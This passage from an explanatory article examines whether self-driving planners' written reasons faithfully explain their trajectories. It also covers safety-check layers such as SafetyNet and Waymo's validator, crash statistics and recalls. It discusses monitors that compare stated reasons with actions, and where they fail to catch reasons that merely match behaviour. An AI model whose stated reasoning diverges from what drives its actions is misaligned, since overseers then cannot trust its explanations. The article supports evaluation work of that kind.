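Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the steering. When Alpamayo 1.5's reason mentioned moving left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes. Alpamayo-R1's did so in 59 of 121. Both rates are close to chance. The public Alpamayo-R1 model had no agreement reward, so its result doesn't contradict the score of 0.85. The test may be too harsh, because it considers only where the trajectory ends. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift, so a car that moves left around a truck and returns to its lane may end on either side.

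AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side stated in its text in 66 of 74 scenes, yet changing the text's meaning had little effect on the trajectory. This is the clearest evidence that agreement and faithfulness are different, since AutoVLA's stated reason predicts the car's direction fairly well but is a poor guide to what caused it.

A faithful reason should also change when its cause disappears. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object mentioned in each model's reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the trajectory did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while the trajectory stayed about the same.

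An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025), replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene and found that planning was largely independent of the reasoning. Its models also planned well without camera images, so they relied little on the images either.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what would affect the car's behaviour, such as whether it would still have driven on if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although its trajectories were the fourth most accurate. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model closest to it, answered 70.6% correctly. Some of the gap may come from the format of the answers, because an answer counted as wrong if the scoring program couldn't read it.

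Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error (−0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the two abilities may still be related. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and saw no change in its trajectory, but they tested only one scene.

Alpamayo 1.5's text therefore has some effect on its driving, more clearly on speed than on steering, but it doesn't reliably explain why the car acted. Software could at least flag contradictions between the text and the trajectory during a drive. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that compare Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason with its trajectory. Such a monitor would catch a car that turns left while its text describes a right turn, but not a stated reason that matches the driving without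 having caused it.

### Cost maps, samples, likelihoods and reasons

Before planners wrote reasons, some displayed a cost map, which assigns a cost to each place on the road at each future moment. The best-known early design, by Zeng and colleagues in 2019, adds up the learned costs along many possible trajectories and picks the one with the lowest total. At the left turn, such a map might show high costs in the oncoming lane for the next four seconds and low costs afterwards. An engineer could change those costs and see whether the car goes sooner.

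However, a map doesn't always determine the trajectory. In *Interpretable Motion Planner for Urban Driving via Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a network to map where a human driver would probably be at each moment. A second network takes these maps as one of its inputs and produces the trajectory, so it can still plan through a place that the map marks as unlikely. The researchers point out that the maps help engineers study bad decisions and add rules, for example by using the maps to score alternative trajectories.

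| Output | What it determines | What it leaves unexplained | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost map | The trajectory, if the planner picks the cheapest one | Why the network gave a place its cost | An engineer, or a crash investigator if the car stored the map |
| Sampled trajectories | The options, if the planner chooses among them | Why the network produced these options and not others | An engineer or investigator; a passenger could follow the chosen one |
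| Likelihood | The choice, together with any goal or safety terms in the score | Why a plan is unusual, and whether it is safe | An engineer comparing plans for the same scene |
| Written reason | Nothing for certain, though it can influence the decoder | How much it influenced the action | A passenger, or an investigator looking for things to test |

These outputs are more useful together. An engineer could keep Alpamayo's written reason fixed and draw 100 trajectories from the decoder. If the reason is to yield but 40 of the trajectories proceed anyway, random noise determined whether the car yielded. The two scores in Deep Imitative Models would show why its search ranked one plan above another, but they mean little to a passenger, who experiences only one plan.

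NVIDIA argues that a written reason alongside the trajectory makes it easier to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This works best if each stage depends on the one before. If the reason is sensible but the trajectory is bad, we learn only that the two don't match, not why the decoder went wrong. Similarly, TransFuser++'s correct box on the blocked road didn't explain its speed.

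The legal argument for written reasons is that regulators and courts will want to know why a car acted as it did, as The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out. The written reason alone is not enough to tell them. If the manufacturer has kept the camera images, the exact version of the model and the random noise, an investigator can rerun the moment before the crash with the reason edited or an object removed. Investigators can also test a planner that writes no reasons, by editing only the images. Without such a test, a court might accept a fluent sentence as the explanation for a crash when the decoder did not use it.

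### Do displays help people anticipate failures?

Most of the user research concerns trust and comfort. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, showing passengers the car's planned trajectory increased their trust, while showing the predicted trajectories of other road users increased their mental workload. So a full plot of every vehicle's sampled futures, though useful to an engineer, might be too much for a passenger to take in.

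Displays of uncertainty had mixed effects. In one study, a simple human-like symbol raised both trust and situational awareness. In another, by Helldin and colleagues, people who saw abstract bars trusted the automation less but took control sooner. Taking control sooner is the closest of these results to a safety benefit, but a developer who judged displays by trust alone would have rejected the bars.

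Displayed confidence also affects people outside the car. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 people played pedestrians in virtual reality while the car displayed how confident it was about yielding to them. They viewed the car more positively when it displayed higher confidence. This helps if the confidence is justified, but an overconfident planner would make the same good impression and might encourage someone to step into the road.

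None of these studies tested a display of a trajectory distribution, or measured whether a display helped people predict or diagnose a planner's failures. Researchers could test this by stopping recorded drives a few seconds before the outcome and asking people whether the car is about to make a mistake. Some would see only the video, and others would also see the sampled trajectories or the planner's written reason. The drives would need to include failures where the written reason sounds convincing, because those are the cases in which a display could make people's predictions worse.

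## Learned planners with separate checks on public roads: SafetyNet and Waymo

A person can't study a plot of each plan before a driverless car carries it out, so software has to check the plans instead. In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues tested this arrangement in San Francisco. They built their planner at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, and trained it on 300 hours of human driving. A layer of hand-written rules could overrule the planner.

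The learned part takes in detected objects and a map, and outputs a single trajectory, its best estimate of the human driver's. It has no trajectory prior, so the results show what a check adds to an imitation planner that produces no alternative trajectories.

### What SafetyNet checks

The layer first tests whether the car can physically follow the trajectory, using limits on acceleration, jerk and steering that the researchers found in vehicle tests. It then checks for traffic violations, such as running a red light, failing to give way or leaving the road. Finally, it compares the car's planned positions with the predicted positions of other road users, and rejects the trajectory if they overlap or come too close in distance or time.

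When a plan fails, the program generates substitutes that follow the lane while keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance from the car ahead or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the original plan. (PC-Diffuser's control barrier function adjusts a plan's speed instead of replacing the plan.) In the left turn, a plan that cuts in front of the oncoming car would fail the right-of-way check, and the car would probably brake instead.

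The table gives events per 1,000 miles in simulation. "Passive" means the car was much slower than the recorded human driver and well behind them.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer cut collisions by 95% but increased passive driving by 30%. A "collision" includes coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road, which partly explains why the planner alone had one every 11 miles. If the car averaged 15 miles an hour, the 80 hours of test recordings cover 1,200 miles, so the layer's rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles may come from only five or six collisions.

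With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners that were trained on less than 50 hours of driving and drove erratically without it. A low collision rate for the whole system is therefore weak evidence that the planner itself drives well.

The layer also helped explain the planner's mistakes. Vitelli and colleagues went through the rejected plans and found, without needing a distribution over trajectories, that the planner cut corners and tended to treat buses as if they were the size of cars.

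On the road, the car drove more than 150 miles with safety drivers on board, and the layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. The paper gives no collision rate for these drives. The simulated rates imply about 14 collisions in 150 miles without the layer and fewer than one with it. But even no collisions over that distance would be compatible with a true rate of up to 20 per 1,000 miles.

### GAD: a generative planner in Shanghai

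In *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested a planner that turns random noise into candidate trajectories and scores them with a learned cost map. Its safety layer checks the candidates from best score to worst and discards any that break its rules. The layer therefore uses alternatives from the learned distribution, whereas SafetyNet needs hand-written ones.

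Each version drove 30 kilometres with safety drivers supervising. "All problems" includes collisions, loss of control, discomfort and departures from the route.

| Planner | Collisions | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation planner with several outputs | 4 | 11 |
| Generative planner | 3 | 7 |
| Generative planner with safety layer and steadier plans | 0 | 4 |
| Conventional rule-based planner | 1 | 3 |

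The paper doesn't define "collision", so some of these may be collisions that the safety drivers prevented. Three collisions are also too few to show much. Even if the safety layer made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance that all three happened with the version without it. The version with the layer was also changed to keep each new plan close to the last one, which may explain part of the difference.

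### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, operates on a far larger scale. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with two parts that interpret the scene. One quickly combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The other is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for rare situations such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. The cars run smaller models trained to reproduce the large model's outputs.

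According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard validation layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and stops the car from following one that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This seems similar to SafetyNet's layer, but Waymo calls its own "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. If part of the layer is learned, it may be as hard to inspect as the planner it checks.

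Waymo says it added the layer partly because pure end-to-end systems are hard to understand. Its head of onboard software told Axios that competitors increasingly rely on such systems (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026), so Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument.

Waymo trains the driver with the help of two other models, a simulator that produces traffic that reacts to the car and a critic that grades the driving. The driver trains by reinforcement learning in simulation. The critic also flags poor driving in logs from the road. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each case, trains the driver on it and tests the new version in the simulator before release. Waymo now has far more driverless mileage than recordings of human drivers. So if the planner contains a trajectory distribution, that distribution no longer simply reflects what people do,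 much like the retrained copy in *Plan-R1*.

The driver, simulator and critic all derive from the same underlying model. Waymo considers this a strength, but it could also lead them to make the same mistakes, as with an ensemble trained on the same recordings. If the model misreads a temporary sign, the critic might fail to detect the driver's error. The decoder that generates trajectories also supplies signals for checking them, so the validation layer may not be entirely separate from the driver.

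Waymo calls its planner a "generative ML model" but doesn't disclose what kind it is, whether it compares several trajectories, or whether it computes their likelihoods. Waymo also doesn't disclose how often the validation layer rejects a plan, what the car does after a rejection, or how the planner would drive without the layer. Vitelli and colleagues published those last three details for SafetyNet.

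### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and mileage.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |
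| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | 13 |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. They include crashes that were another driver's fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most.

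People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other outcomes for underreporting.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies the same method to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the underlying data so others can repeat the calculation. This is strong evidence that the service as a whole is involved in far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the same kinds of street.

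The reduction was largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

The comparison leaves out freeways. It also pools every software version since the service began, so it can't show whether a particular planner was better than the one before. The cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it without driving better than a sober, attentive person.

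### School buses, floods and closed lanes

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing lights and then drove past them. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes this to an August 2025 update that changed how the cars' software predicts other road users' intentions. The software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo corrected the software on 3,067 vehicles by 17 November, and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

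This explanation is more specific than a likelihood or a sampled trajectory, because it connects the driving to the software's judgement that the car is blocking the bus. But most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The explanation may have been correct but covered only some of the causes.

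At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The error came from outside the planner, so inspecting the car's candidate trajectories would not have revealed it. A validation layer that accepted the answer would also have had no basis for rejecting the plan.

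NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

Another recall resembles the earlier flooded-street example. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. The recall notice doesn't explain why the cars drove on, so it isn't evidence that an overconfident trajectory prior caused the problem.

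Waymo has found it harder to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. In a separate 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that the cars could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but the problem recurred. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, after three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame. Waymo then halted freeway trips everywhere.

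Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic, and Waymo completed the update for that recall on 6 November. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

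Most of these errors don't show up in the crash comparison because it excludes freeways and incidents without a crash, such as passing a school bus without hitting anyone. A service can therefore have a low crash rate and still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly.

### Why the road record can't isolate the planner

Waymo's crash rate reflects its sensors, detailed maps, choice of operating areas, remote assistants and validation layer as well as its planner. Other companies differ in several of these at once. Even a rough comparison of their crash rates is impossible, because operators have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out. (The IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group.)

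A direct test would run the same car with and without the trajectory prior, keeping everything else fixed. No operator has published one. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a road test would need about 530 million miles per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in that rate. That is nearly twice the distance Waymo's comparison covers.

The validation layer would also hide much of any difference between the planners, as SafetyNet's did. Counting how often the layer overrides each planner would be a more sensitive test and would require far fewer miles.

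### What regulators ask for

The federal requirements behind this record apply mainly after something has gone wrong. Operators must report crashes, and a company that recalls a vehicle must describe the defect, how it was found and the remedy. Investigators can ask for more about the design. In its first school bus investigation, NHTSA set out to examine how Waymo's system is designed to comply with school bus laws. California can also restrict a company's permit, and its freeway ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

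Under these requirements, a company doesn't have to use a planner that lets outsiders inspect its candidate trajectories, likelihoods or reasons. It could use an end-to-end policy, as long as it could describe and fix the policy's faults.

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) calls for national regulation based on a safety case, a formal argument that a system is safe enough to drive without a person. The safety case would explain the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. This would require more evidence before deployment than a crash report provides. But a company could still explain how its planner fits into the system and rely on test results for the planner itself, without showing why the planner chooses one trajectory over another.
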